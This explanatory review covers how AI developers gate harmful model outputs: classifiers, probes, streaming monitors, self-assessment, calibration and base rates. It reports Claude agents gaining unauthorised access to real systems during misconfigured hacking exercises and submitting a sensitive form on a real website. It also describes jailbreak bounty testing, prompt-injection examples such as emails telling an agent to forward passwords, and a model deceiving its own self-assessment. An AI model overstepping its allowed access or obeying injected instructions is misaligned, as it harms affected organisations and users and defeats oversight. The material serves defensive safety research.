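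This gave better protection but used 50% more compute than the separate classifiers, so they built two versions that needed less compute. They tested all four systems by offering people up to $35,000 for getting answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

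| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative compute added | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Attackers found about half as many vulnerabilities per attempt in the exchange classifier as in the separate classifiers, but the counts are small. At the old system's rate, they would have found about four in 226,000 attempts, so finding only two could be luck. The three newer systems together provide better evidence, with eight vulnerabilities where the old rate would give about 19. However, Anthropic changed some of the questions, the rewards and the protected model during the testing.

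### A probe that screens all traffic

In the two-stage cascade, the lightweight classifier that selects exchanges for the stronger one used about 77% of the compute because it processed all the traffic. To save much more, Cunningham and colleagues needed a first stage that used almost no compute.

They used a probe, which at each token t calculates

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

where ψ_t joins the hidden states from all the layers into one long list, and W and b are learned. For a model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

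Training such a probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two responses can share a harmless opening and then diverge, one into dangerous detail and the other into something innocent. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% chance of harm throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead averaged the scores over 16 tokens, giving z̄_t, and weighted the training error at each token by

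w_t = exp( z̄_t / τ ) / Σ_s exp( z̄_s / τ )

where the sum runs over the token positions in the exchange and τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on high scores. Tokens that already look harmful get most of the weight, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, any confident alarm gets a high weight and therefore a large penalty, which suits a system that stops a response at the first alarm. The averaging keeps a single odd token from raising an alarm.

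In the final system, the probe follows every exchange as the model writes. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then combines their scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The probe and the classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone. Their mistakes were also more independent than those of two separate classifiers, so each could catch some attacks the other missed.

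The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions in enough detail, though one may still exist. Nobody in the reward programme found a jailbreak that drew nearly full detail on all the questions from the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with much effort and automated tools.

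The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic without blocking it. Anthropic compares this with 0.38% for the 2025 classifiers and reports an 87% drop. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with separate classifiers, its refusal rate was only 0.073%. Most of the drop therefore came from changes other than judging the whole exchange.

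### Training the model to write a safer response

A gate can only stop a response or let it through. With GPT-5, OpenAI also changed how it trains its models, so that they more often answer a risky request with something safe enough to let through. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes this change.

OpenAI gives the example of two prompts that ask for the same technical details on how to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The first reads like an engineering exercise, and the second begins "Tell me how to". OpenAI's earlier model o3, which had learned to refuse prompts that seemed malicious, answered the first in full and refused the second. GPT-5 did not provide the figures even for the engineering version, but it referred the user to fire-safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for equipment suppliers.

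OpenAI's method rewards each training response i with

r_i = h_i · s_i

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A more serious violation lowers s further. A response can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives. Suppose a full answer to a dangerous request has h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a general overview has h = 0.6 and s = 1. These invented scores give rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to write the overview.

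OpenAI rewrote its policy to depend on whether the response would make wrongdoing materially easier, instead of whether the user wanted instructions for it. Someone who asks how car thieves operate can now get a broad account of well-known methods. But the prompt still matters. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

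Yuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and had another model grade the responses. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and by 10 on malicious ones. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so better evidence about the training comes from a second comparison, between two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The version trained on safe completions was safer on ambiguous prompts and about as safe on malicious ones.

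Human reviewers compared the same two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion responses as safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53% of cases and the other version's in 30%.

The remaining failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts about biological risks, the grading model put 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses in the two most harmful of four categories, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Some other gains are less impressive than they look. On malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. But the scale gives a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with safety advice 2, so adding safety advice to refusals could account for much of that gain.

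This training weakens the case for a strict gate at the prompt. If a model usually responds to a risky request with a safe partial answer, blocking the request removes that answer and prevents little harm. Some work on better responses still keeps refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) leaves the boundary between answering and refusing unchanged and tries to make the refusals more constructive.

### Watching the response as the model writes it

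A separate guard can also monitor a response in progress, but it has to process the new text as it arrives. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that avoids this work by using the answering model's hidden states, as Anthropic's probe does. The monitor is designed for responses that become harmful without openly toxic wording, such as sympathetic advice that drifts towards encouraging self-harm.

At each token, the monitor calculates three scores. The first, f, estimates whether harmful text is about to begin. The second, c, measures signs that the response is supportive or cautious, because a good response to someone in distress can resemble a dangerous one. The third, r, measures how far the response has moved in an unsafe direction for that particular prompt. The monitor combines and smooths them:

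g_t = f_t − α · c_t + β · r_t

m_t = 0.3 · g_t + 0.7 · m_{t−1}

It raises an alarm when m_t reaches a threshold. The constants α and β set the weight of the second and third scores.

The monitor added 2.34% to the average response time of Qwen3 8B, while Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate guard that checks text as it is generated, added 79.40%. Running WildGuard on the growing text every eight tokens added 216.74%. The test used only 63 prompts and stopped each response at 64 tokens, but it is a fair indication of how much time a monitor saves by reusing hidden states.

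The evidence on accuracy is weaker. On a set of harmful and harmless advice, *AERIC*'s monitor had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.822 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. On a harder set of conversations, it scored 0.714 against 0.683. Another test used only harmful requests and counted how often each monitor raised an alarm within 64 tokens. With Qwen3 8B on one set of requests, *AERIC*'s monitor raised an alarm in time for 64% of them and Qwen3Guard-Stream for 11%. That result is hard to interpret because the test didn't check whether the responses were harmful, so an alarm on a polite refusal counted as a success. *AERIC* also set its monitor's threshold to allow alarms on up to 10% of safe responses in separate data, but used the other guards' standard settings.

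Defenders of early gates can also cite the same test, because nearly nine in ten of those alarms came within the first eight tokens of the response. Much of the signal may already have been present at the end of the prompt, although *AERIC* doesn't report a score from before the first token. Other researchers have tested forecasts from the first token.

### Asking the model about the conversation it has just had

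The latest possible check comes after the model has finished responding. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused it, and how urgently a person should review the case. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

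On Claude Fable 5, this method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another model, so they don't count harmful conversations that both miss. The method takes little compute because the system still has Claude's processing of the conversation in memory, so Claude only has to process the instruction and generate a few tokens.

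凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, puts the added compute at under 2% and reports that the method improves with model size. In a test of four sizes at a false positive rate of 1%, the smallest model caught about 16% of violations and the largest caught 96%. In one experiment, Anthropic removed all fraud examples from the training data, and Claude still caught at least 80% of fraud cases.

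However, the method works poorly as a real-time gate. According to 凤凰网, blocking conversations with it would lower attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers learn from each block which message to reword. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background and groups the flags by customer every night. In this way, the company found one customer with more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse and reported the case to the US authorities' clearing house for such cases. A 1% false positive rate is also easier to accept when the method runs in the background. A gate with that rate would interrupt 10,000 of every million harmless conversations, while a background system would only have to rank them for review.

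O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that an attacker who has talked the model into cooperating may also have influenced its self-assessment, whereas a separate classifier is isolated from that persuasion. But a model can give a harmful response and still recognise the request as harmful. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the queries it had correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large more than half. These older models may not be representative, and the result supports early gates equally well, since asking the same question before the response could have stopped those answers. O'Shei's objection is stronger for a model that deliberately deceives its users, because it could lie in the assessment too.

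### What it costs to wait

Judging full responses wastes the computation spent on those that are discarded, as advocates of early gates point out, but the waste is small for a harm gate that rarely blocks anything. If Anthropic's final system stopped 0.05% of responses only at the end, it would waste about 0.05% of the computation spent on writing, assuming those responses were of average length. The waste is much larger for a gate against wrong answers. In the earlier example, Chow's rule withheld 300 of 1,000 answers, so a gate that waited for each full answer would discard about 30% of the model's work. Reasoning models make this worse, since hard questions tend to produce the longest responses.

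How much harm a partly shown response can do depends on the subject. The first few lines about a weapon are often of little use, but one sentence may be enough to harm a person considering suicide. Holding the text back until the check is complete can cause a long delay. In *AERIC*'s test, Qwen3 8B took about 1.2 seconds to write up to 64 tokens. At that speed, a user would wait almost 20 seconds for the first word of a 1,000-token response if the check had to cover all of it.

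Waiting for the response before judging it is most dangerous with *agents*, models that use tools to carry out tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. The company reports minimal real-world impact from this and similar cases, but a system can't withdraw a submitted form the way it can delete a draft.

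Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes more serious cases. In four hacking exercises, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. They had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an error in the set-up had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of past tests. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only after discovering in August that the search had missed some records. It then widened the search to 481 million records, used Claude to review 9.2 million of them, and found no other cases as serious.

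In these incidents, a gate at the prompt would have had little evidence to act on, because the prompts described authorised exercises and the danger came from a faulty connection that the testers didn't know about. A gate that checked each command before the system ran it would have had a better chance of stopping the intrusions, though it would have delayed every step. Defenders of early gates can still cite the incidents as evidence that discovering harm afterwards is too late.

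## How far the prompt settles the outcome

A check on the prompt can prevent a bad response only if the prompt gives enough evidence that one is coming. Better predictors can extract more of this evidence, but randomness in the model's responses limits how accurate any predictor can be.

### The sampling limit

When a model samples its tokens at random, each prompt x has a probability p(x) that the response will be bad. The best an input-side predictor can do is report p(x) exactly. Let z be 1 if a response is bad and 0 if not, and let s be the predictor's score. Over many responses to the same prompt, the average squared error is

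E[ (s − z)² ] = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the predictor's own error, which is zero when s equals p. The second comes from sampling, and no score based on the prompt can reduce it. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding result for a whole set of prompts, where the remaining error is the average of p(1 − p).

Take one prompt with p = 0.5 and another with p = 0.01. For the first, the remaining error is 0.25, the highest possible, and any guess about a single response is wrong half the time. For the second it is 0.0099, and guessing "good" is right 99 times in 100. If half of all requests are of each kind, the average remaining error is 0.13. A predictor that knew only the overall rate of bad outputs, 25.5%, would have an error of 0.19. Knowing the prompt therefore removes about 32% of the uncertainty. In general,

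share settled by the prompt = 1 − average of p(1 − p) / [ p̄(1 − p̄) ]

where p̄ is the overall rate of bad outputs.

A small remaining error can still cause a lot of harm across many requests. If each of a million requests has a 0.01 probability of producing a bad output, about 10,000 outputs will be bad, even though the forecast for each request is nearly always right.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the probability of a harmful or wrong output either 0 or 1, apart from small hardware effects, so in principle the prompt determines the output. But a predictor may have to do the model's computation to work out the result, which may be one reason forecasts become less accurate when a model reasons for longer.

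### What repeated sampling has found

Yang and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question and trained probes to estimate the share of correct answers from the question alone. The table shows both sources of error for GPT-OSS-20B. The sampling error can be calculated from the score they publish for random guessing, which equals 1/3 minus the average of p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers to a question.

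| Questions | Error from sampling | Probe's own error |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.027 | 0.022 |
| AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 0.096 | 0.097 |
| GPQA (difficult science) | 0.095 | 0.146 |

The probe's own error is at least as large as the error from sampling on every set except MATH-500, so predictors of wrong answers could still improve a lot before reaching the limit set by sampling. On GPQA, asking the model to estimate its chance of success and adjusting those estimates with training data reduced the predictor's own error to 0.090.

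*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and another model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 responses. Across the five responses at a temperature of 1.0, the share was 13% to 24%. At a temperature of zero, it was still 5% to 12%, because of rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistent labelling.

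The unstable requests, those for which fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label, were concentrated in a few subjects. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. A predictor can therefore learn on which subjects its forecasts are least reliable, even if it can't forecast the individual responses.

Twenty attempts are too few to detect small probabilities. Angell, Singhal and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026). When Llama 3.1 8B took the most probable token at every step, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. In 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74.0% of them. If the probability of a harmful response is one in 10,000,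 a forecast of "safe" is almost always right for one response, but someone who sends the request 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful response.

Small changes in wording can also change p enormously. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get past any safeguards. Llama 3.1 8B had about one chance in eight million of responding harmfully to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The chance was 28% for the most dangerous of the 25 versions, which had almost the same meaning but used the phrase "leading method" and the word "stances". A label for what the user is requesting can't capture such differences, so a predictor of outcomes has to learn how a particular model responds to particular wordings.

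Larger models may be more predictable. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked models whether they would refuse a request, then sent them the same request in a new conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its own behaviour correctly 95.7% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 88.9% of the time. On requests that a model refused only sometimes, accuracy fell to 78–79% for Sonnet 4.5 and 66–69% for GPT-5.2.

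This is good evidence that the prompt settles most refusals by these models. Gondil also concludes that truly ambiguous requests are rare, because models refused almost none of them between 40% and 60% of the time. But the test used only three wordings of each request, usually with one response to each, so the measured refusal rate was almost always going to be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, none of which falls in that range. Testing each request many more times might reveal many ambiguous ones.

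### One set of prompts, seven models

Mishra and colleagues made the largest comparison of prompts with outcomes. They had seven open models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, each answer the same 6,000 prompts once. The prompts came from four public collections. After they dropped 56 responses without a clear verdict, 41,944 prompt–response pairs remained. The response was harmful in 1,535 of them (3.66%).

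Each prompt's original collection labeled it malicious or benign, but this label matched the verdict on the response in only 50.46% of prompt-response pairs. The models also failed on different prompts. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one model, 159 drew one from exactly one model and only 18 from all seven.

Mishra and colleagues then trained five classifiers to predict whether a response was harmful and tested them with and without the response. The table gives their AUPRC. Guessing would score 0.036.

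| Classifier | Prompt only | Prompt and full response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 |

With the first 30% of the response, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full-response AUPRC. For four of the five, most of the gain came within the first 10%.

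These results support checking the response, but they understate how much the prompt reveals. The 50.46% agreement is especially misleading because 2,658 of the 3,178 prompts labelled malicious got that label for containing a *prompt injection*, text that tries to override a model's instructions. A prompt can contain an injection, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, without asking for anything dangerous.

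The published totals also imply that about 97% of the harmful responses came from prompts labelled malicious. Roughly 7% of the responses to those prompts were harmful, compared with 0.2% or 0.3% of the responses to benign ones. A filter that blocked every prompt labelled malicious would therefore prevent nearly all the harmful responses, but it would also block about half of all requests. The labels disagree with the outcomes mainly because most prompts labelled malicious received harmless responses.

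The differences between models are a good reason not to use one label for all of them. They matter less to an operator who knows which model will answer and can train a predictor on that model's outcomes. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, since each model answered each prompt only once. Even if all seven models were equally likely to respond harmfully to a prompt, with p = 0.5, they would all do so in only one of 128 rounds on average.

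The prompt-only classifiers didn't know which model would answer, so they had to give all seven models the same score on each prompt. On average, three of the seven failed on each of the 509 prompts. Even a classifier that flagged exactly those prompts would have been wrong about more than half of the prompt-model pairs it flagged, so part of the gap in the table comes from not telling the classifiers which model would answer.

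The classifiers had also been trained on prompts together with responses, but Mishra and colleagues tested them on prompts alone. Llama Guard's fall to 0.052 mostly shows that it had learned to rely on the response, since the other four classifiers scored more than ten times the base rate on the same prompts. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier trained only on prompts might do better. The probes that Han and colleagues trained on outcomes predicted them accurately from hidden states before the first token, which suggests that a prompt can reveal much more than this table indicates. But their data differed, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

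The 30% result also has practical limits. The length of a response isn't known until it ends, so a gate can't be set to act at exactly the 30% point. Mishra and colleagues also didn't run a monitor that stops responses, and the models they tested are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Size alone doesn't determine safety, however, since the largest model they tested, Gemma 3 27B, had the highest rate of harmful responses, 6.2%.

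Comparing different responses to the same prompt is a cleaner way to measure what the response adds. *SafeRI* (2026) paired each prompt with a safe and an unsafe response opening, and its classifier detected the unsafe ones with an F1 of 0.90. A classifier given only the prompt would have to label both openings the same, so its F1 couldn't exceed 0.67. But the safe openings refused or redirected the request and the unsafe ones showed willingness to comply, so they were probably easier to tell apart than many real responses.

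### Forecasting from the first token

Wang and colleagues' method, ForeSight, predicts whether a response will be harmful after the model has generated one token. To train it, they generated full responses with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and labelled each as harmful or harmless. For each layer, they fitted a linear classifier to the hidden states after the first token, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. They kept the hidden-state dimensions with the largest weights, up to 35% of the total weight, and grouped those whose values rose and fell together across the training examples.

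ForeSight averages each group, gives more weight to layers that predicted well on validation data, and passes the result to a small neural network that estimates the probability of harm. In one test, this reduced 92,160 numbers to 648 and raised accuracy.

The next table gives F1 scores averaged over five sets of prompts. Latent Guard is the detector based on the harmfulness signal, retrained here on first-token hidden states.

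| Detector | Evidence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForeSight | Hidden states after one token | 73.1 | 76.7 |
| Latent Guard | Hidden states after one token | 62.6 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | Prompt and ten tokens | 61.5 | 55.1 |
| MULI | Probabilities of early tokens | 54.4 | 49.1 |
| RoBERTa | First ten tokens | 44.7 | 48.2 |

ForeSight's lead over Latent Guard on Qwen is much smaller than it looks. The published accuracies imply that ForeSight's F1 is an average of the scores for harmful and harmless responses, while Latent Guard's covers only the harmful ones. Calculated the same way, Latent Guard's F1 would be about 71.7 on Qwen and 62.3 on Llama. ForeSight would still be ahead on average, but by 5 points on Qwen instead of 28.

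Some of the Qwen test sets also contain very few harmful responses. On HarmEval, one of the five sets, the judges agreed on only nine harmful responses across the training, validation and test splits. The published accuracies are consistent with a test split containing just one, in which case ForeSight's F1 of 83.1 on HarmEval depends on that single response.

ForeSight transferred poorly to other sets of prompts. When Wang and colleagues trained it on one set and tested it on the other four, its average F1 was 52.3 on Llama and 63.3 on Qwen. These tests left out the responses on which the judges disagreed, which were 24% of Llama's and 13% of Qwen's. ForeSight's scores for those responses tended to rise with the number of judges who considered them harmful, but the average rank correlation was only 0.34.

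Predicting the outcome may not require the first output token. Wang and colleagues found that a ForeSight classifier was less accurate when applied to hidden states from before that token, which they interpret as evidence that the token adds information. But they had trained the classifier on hidden states from after the token. As in the test by Mishra and colleagues, a predictor trained for the earlier position might do better.

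One small experiment supports the idea that the first token can change the outcome. Wang and colleagues took 25 prompts to which Llama had responded harmfully and used ForeSight to look for a less risky first token. It found one for 21 prompts, and 17 of the new responses were safe. They don't report how many would have been safe if Llama had generated another response without ForeSight, so some of this improvement could be chance.

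### Training on probabilities instead of single outcomes

Most of these predictors learn from one response per prompt. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, instead stopped a response after 5 to 15 tokens, sampled 16 continuations and used the share of harmful ones as the label:

Ĉ = (1/16) · Σ_n J(continuation n)

where J is 1 if a judge model considers the complete response harmful and 0 if not. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) had already used sampled continuations to label partial responses. Sixteen samples give a fairly rough estimate. In one check, 3.6% of the safe-or-unsafe decisions changed when Huang and colleagues used 128.

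At each step, ProbGuard receives the 50 most probable next tokens with their probabilities, so it has information about likely alternatives as well as the token generated. It doesn't need the model's hidden states. After ten tokens from Qwen3 8B, ProbGuard's average squared error on one set of prompts was 0.014, compared with 0.115 for the best competing method.

That comparison measures how close each score came to the sampled risk, so it leaves out the unavoidable error of p(1 − p). It doesn't show that ProbGuard can forecast single responses with an error of 0.014. Most of ProbGuard's advantage seems to come from the labels, since a version trained on the same labels but given only the tokens the model chose had an error of 0.016.

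ProbGuard's error fell only from 0.0174 after 5 tokens to 0.0157 after 20. Much of the evidence may therefore be in the prompt or the first few words of the response, but Huang and colleagues didn't test ProbGuard on the prompt alone. The developers' model card, hosted by FriendliAI, warns that the risk also depends on how the operator samples from the model, and recommends also checking the response in high-risk uses.

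### Information that arrives after the prompt

A conversation can start with harmless questions and become dangerous later. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* that safety tests with fixed sequences of prompts often miss such failures. Angell and colleagues would need a simulated user to extend their estimates to whole conversations, because each new user message depends on the model's last reply. The probability, at the first message, that a conversation will lead to harm is therefore an average over everything the user might write next, so it can differ between groups of users of the same model.

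Agents also read text that the user didn't write. A request to summarise unread email is harmless, but one of the emails may contain a prompt injection, such as an instruction to forward passwords. A predictor given only the original request can't detect that instruction.

*JANUS* (2026) measured how much better a guard stops attacks when it sees more of the record of an agent's task. On average, attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time when the guard had only the first quarter of the record, 17.5% with half, 12.1% with three quarters and 7.2% with all of it. A guard in real use would have the full record only at the end, when the agent might already have done the damage.

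A guard can also try to forecast the consequences of an agent's next action. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that relying more heavily on such forecasts didn't steadily improve safety. Letting the forecasts constrain the agent's actions sometimes made agents safer, but the benefit varied between models and environments. It also used much more compute and could reduce the number of tasks completed.

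A simpler solution is to run the gate again whenever new text arrives. Each check still comes before the model's next output, but it covers the conversation and tool results so far. An exchange classifier can also cover the response in progress.

### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies combines repeated sampling with a separate predictor trained for each amount of evidence. A researcher could do this by sampling 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, some ordinary and some harmful, from one model at the settings its operator uses. That would produce 100,000 responses, about two and a half times as many as Mishra and colleagues collected.

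For rare harmful responses, the researcher could use the method of Angell and colleagues, which samples from a version of the model altered to comply more often and then corrects for the alteration:

p̂(x) = (1/k) · Σ_i h(y_i) · P_original(y_i | x) / P_altered(y_i | x)

Here h is 1 if response y_i is harmful and 0 if not, k is the number of samples, and each P is the probability the model gives that response. This method can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 with about 500 samples, but it requires access to the model's weights.

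These estimates would show how much of the uncertainty the prompt settles. The researcher would then train equally large predictors on the prompt alone and on the prompt plus one token, ten tokens or all of the response, and test them on unfamiliar subjects. If the prompt settles most of the uncertainty and the prompt-only predictor comes close to the sampling limit, waiting for the response would improve a gate's accuracy only slightly. If the prompt settles most of it but the predictor falls well short of the limit, better predictors might make waiting unnecessary. If the prompt settles only a small share, the gate has to check the response.

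The researcher would need to run the experiment separately for wrong and unsafe outputs, and on at least one large model that reasons at length. For agent tasks, the researcher would also need to draw new samples each time a document or tool result arrives, because p can change at every step.

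## Whether the scores can be trusted as probabilities

Under Chow's rule, a gate withholds an output when the probability that it is bad exceeds c/L, the loss from withholding an output divided by the loss from a bad one. This works only if the gate's score is a probability. AUROC can't show whether it is, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose one gate scores three requests at 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and another scores the same requests at 60%, 90% and 99%. Both gates rank the requests identically, so they have the same AUROC, but with c/L at 2% the first withholds one output and the second withholds all three.

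An operator could ignore what the scores mean and choose a threshold that gives an acceptable number of false alarms. AUROC is also a poor guide to how well a detector works at that threshold, because it averages over every threshold, including many that no operator would use. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) tested probes that all had an AUROC above 0.96, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the share of harmful prompts they caught differed by up to 34 percentage points. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports a mean AUROC of 0.962 for jailbreak detection but a recall of only 41.6% under a tight limit on false alarms. AUROC can be high while recall is low when attacks score higher than most harmless prompts but lower than the few harmless prompts that determine the threshold.

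A comparison between a monitor and the model's own refusals is fairer when both raise the same number of false alarms. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) set each monitor to flag as many harmless prompts as the model refused, then counted the harmful prompts it caught. Across 15 models and a set of reworded prompts, the monitors had no advantage over the models' refusals.

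### Measuring and repairing calibration

A gate is *calibrated* if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the requests it scores at 20% lead to a bad output. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured the mismatch with the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sorted predictions into bins by confidence and calculated

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · | acc_m − conf_m |

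where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m, acc_m the share of them that were right and conf_m their average confidence. Suppose a gate scores 900 requests at 2% and 100 at 90%, and that 9 of the first group and 60 of the second turn out bad. The gaps are 1 and 30 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 points. That looks small, although the gate is off by 30 points on the requests it would flag.

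The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome:

Brier = (1/n) · Σ_i ( s_i − y_i )²

where y_i is 1 if the output was bad and 0 if not. A score of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if the output is bad and 0.81 if it is good. Unlike ECE, the Brier score also improves when a gate gets better at separating good cases from bad ones. It includes the error from random sampling, which no predictor can remove.

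When bad outputs are rare, a useless gate can get excellent results on both expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and a gate gives every request a 0.01% probability of harm, its ECE is zero and its Brier score is 0.0001, but it can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Guo and colleagues found that large modern networks tend to be overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. The simplest repair is *temperature scaling*, which divides the classifier's raw score z by a constant T:

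q = σ( z / T ), with z = log[ s / (1 − s) ]

where σ turns the result back into a probability. With T = 2, a score of 99% becomes 91%, 90% becomes 75%, and 50% stays at 50%. The developer chooses T on labelled examples that the classifier wasn't trained on. The ranking doesn't change, so AUROC doesn't either. On one image classifier, Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% this way, but they assumed that future cases would resemble the ones used to choose T.

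Temperature scaling also needs scores that vary. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested two guards for text and images. Temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error of the guard that only outputs a label from 4.3% to 1.5%. The other guard reasons before giving its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were 0 or 1. No temperature can separate tied scores, and at a false positive rate of 1% this guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

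### When harm is rare

The base rate of harmful requests affects how likely a flagged request is to be harmful. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and a gate catches 95% of the harmful ones, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful requests in a million.

| False positive rate | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95 | 5,000 | 2% |
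| 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 0.005% | 95 | 50 | 66% |

On a test set that is half harmful, about 99.5% of the requests that the gate in the top row flagged would be harmful. With real traffic, 98% of its flags would be false alarms. Flagging may still be worthwhile, since Chow's rule supports it when a bad output does more than about 54 times as much harm as a false alarm. But the operator can't tell a user or a human reviewer that a flagged request is probably harmful.

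Detectors of hijacked agents can produce mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined one with an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of tasks were under attack, a threshold meant to catch 80% of the attacks would produce about 12 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% were under attack, only one alert in 250 would be right.

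Precision depends on both the base rate and how easily the harmless cases are mistaken for attacks. With 2% of tasks under attack, the same detector's precision was 11.7% when the other tasks were all ordinary and 3.9% when they were all deliberately difficult. A published precision is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the harmless cases.

### Correcting a score for the base rate

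Developers often train classifiers on far more harmful data than users send. If harmful prompts and harmless prompts each look the same in training as in use, and only their proportions differ, an operator can correct the score with

corrected odds = s / (1 − s) × [ π / (1 − π) ] / [ π₀ / (1 − π₀) ]

where π is the real base rate and π₀ the share of harmful prompts in the training data.

A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. If half the training data is harmful, the training odds are 1, and if the real rate is one in 10,000, the base odds are 1/9,999. The corrected odds are then 9/9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. The original score would have to be 0.995 for a corrected probability of 2%, and 0.9999 for 50%.

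Predictors of wrong answers need a much smaller correction because wrong answers are more common. If the model fails on 10% of requests, a score of 0.9 from a predictor trained on data that was half failures corresponds to a 50% chance of failure.

Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it only multiplies the log-odds by a constant, while a change of base rate adds a constant to them, here −9.2. Methods that fit both constants, such as Platt scaling, can make it if they are fitted to data with the real base rate.

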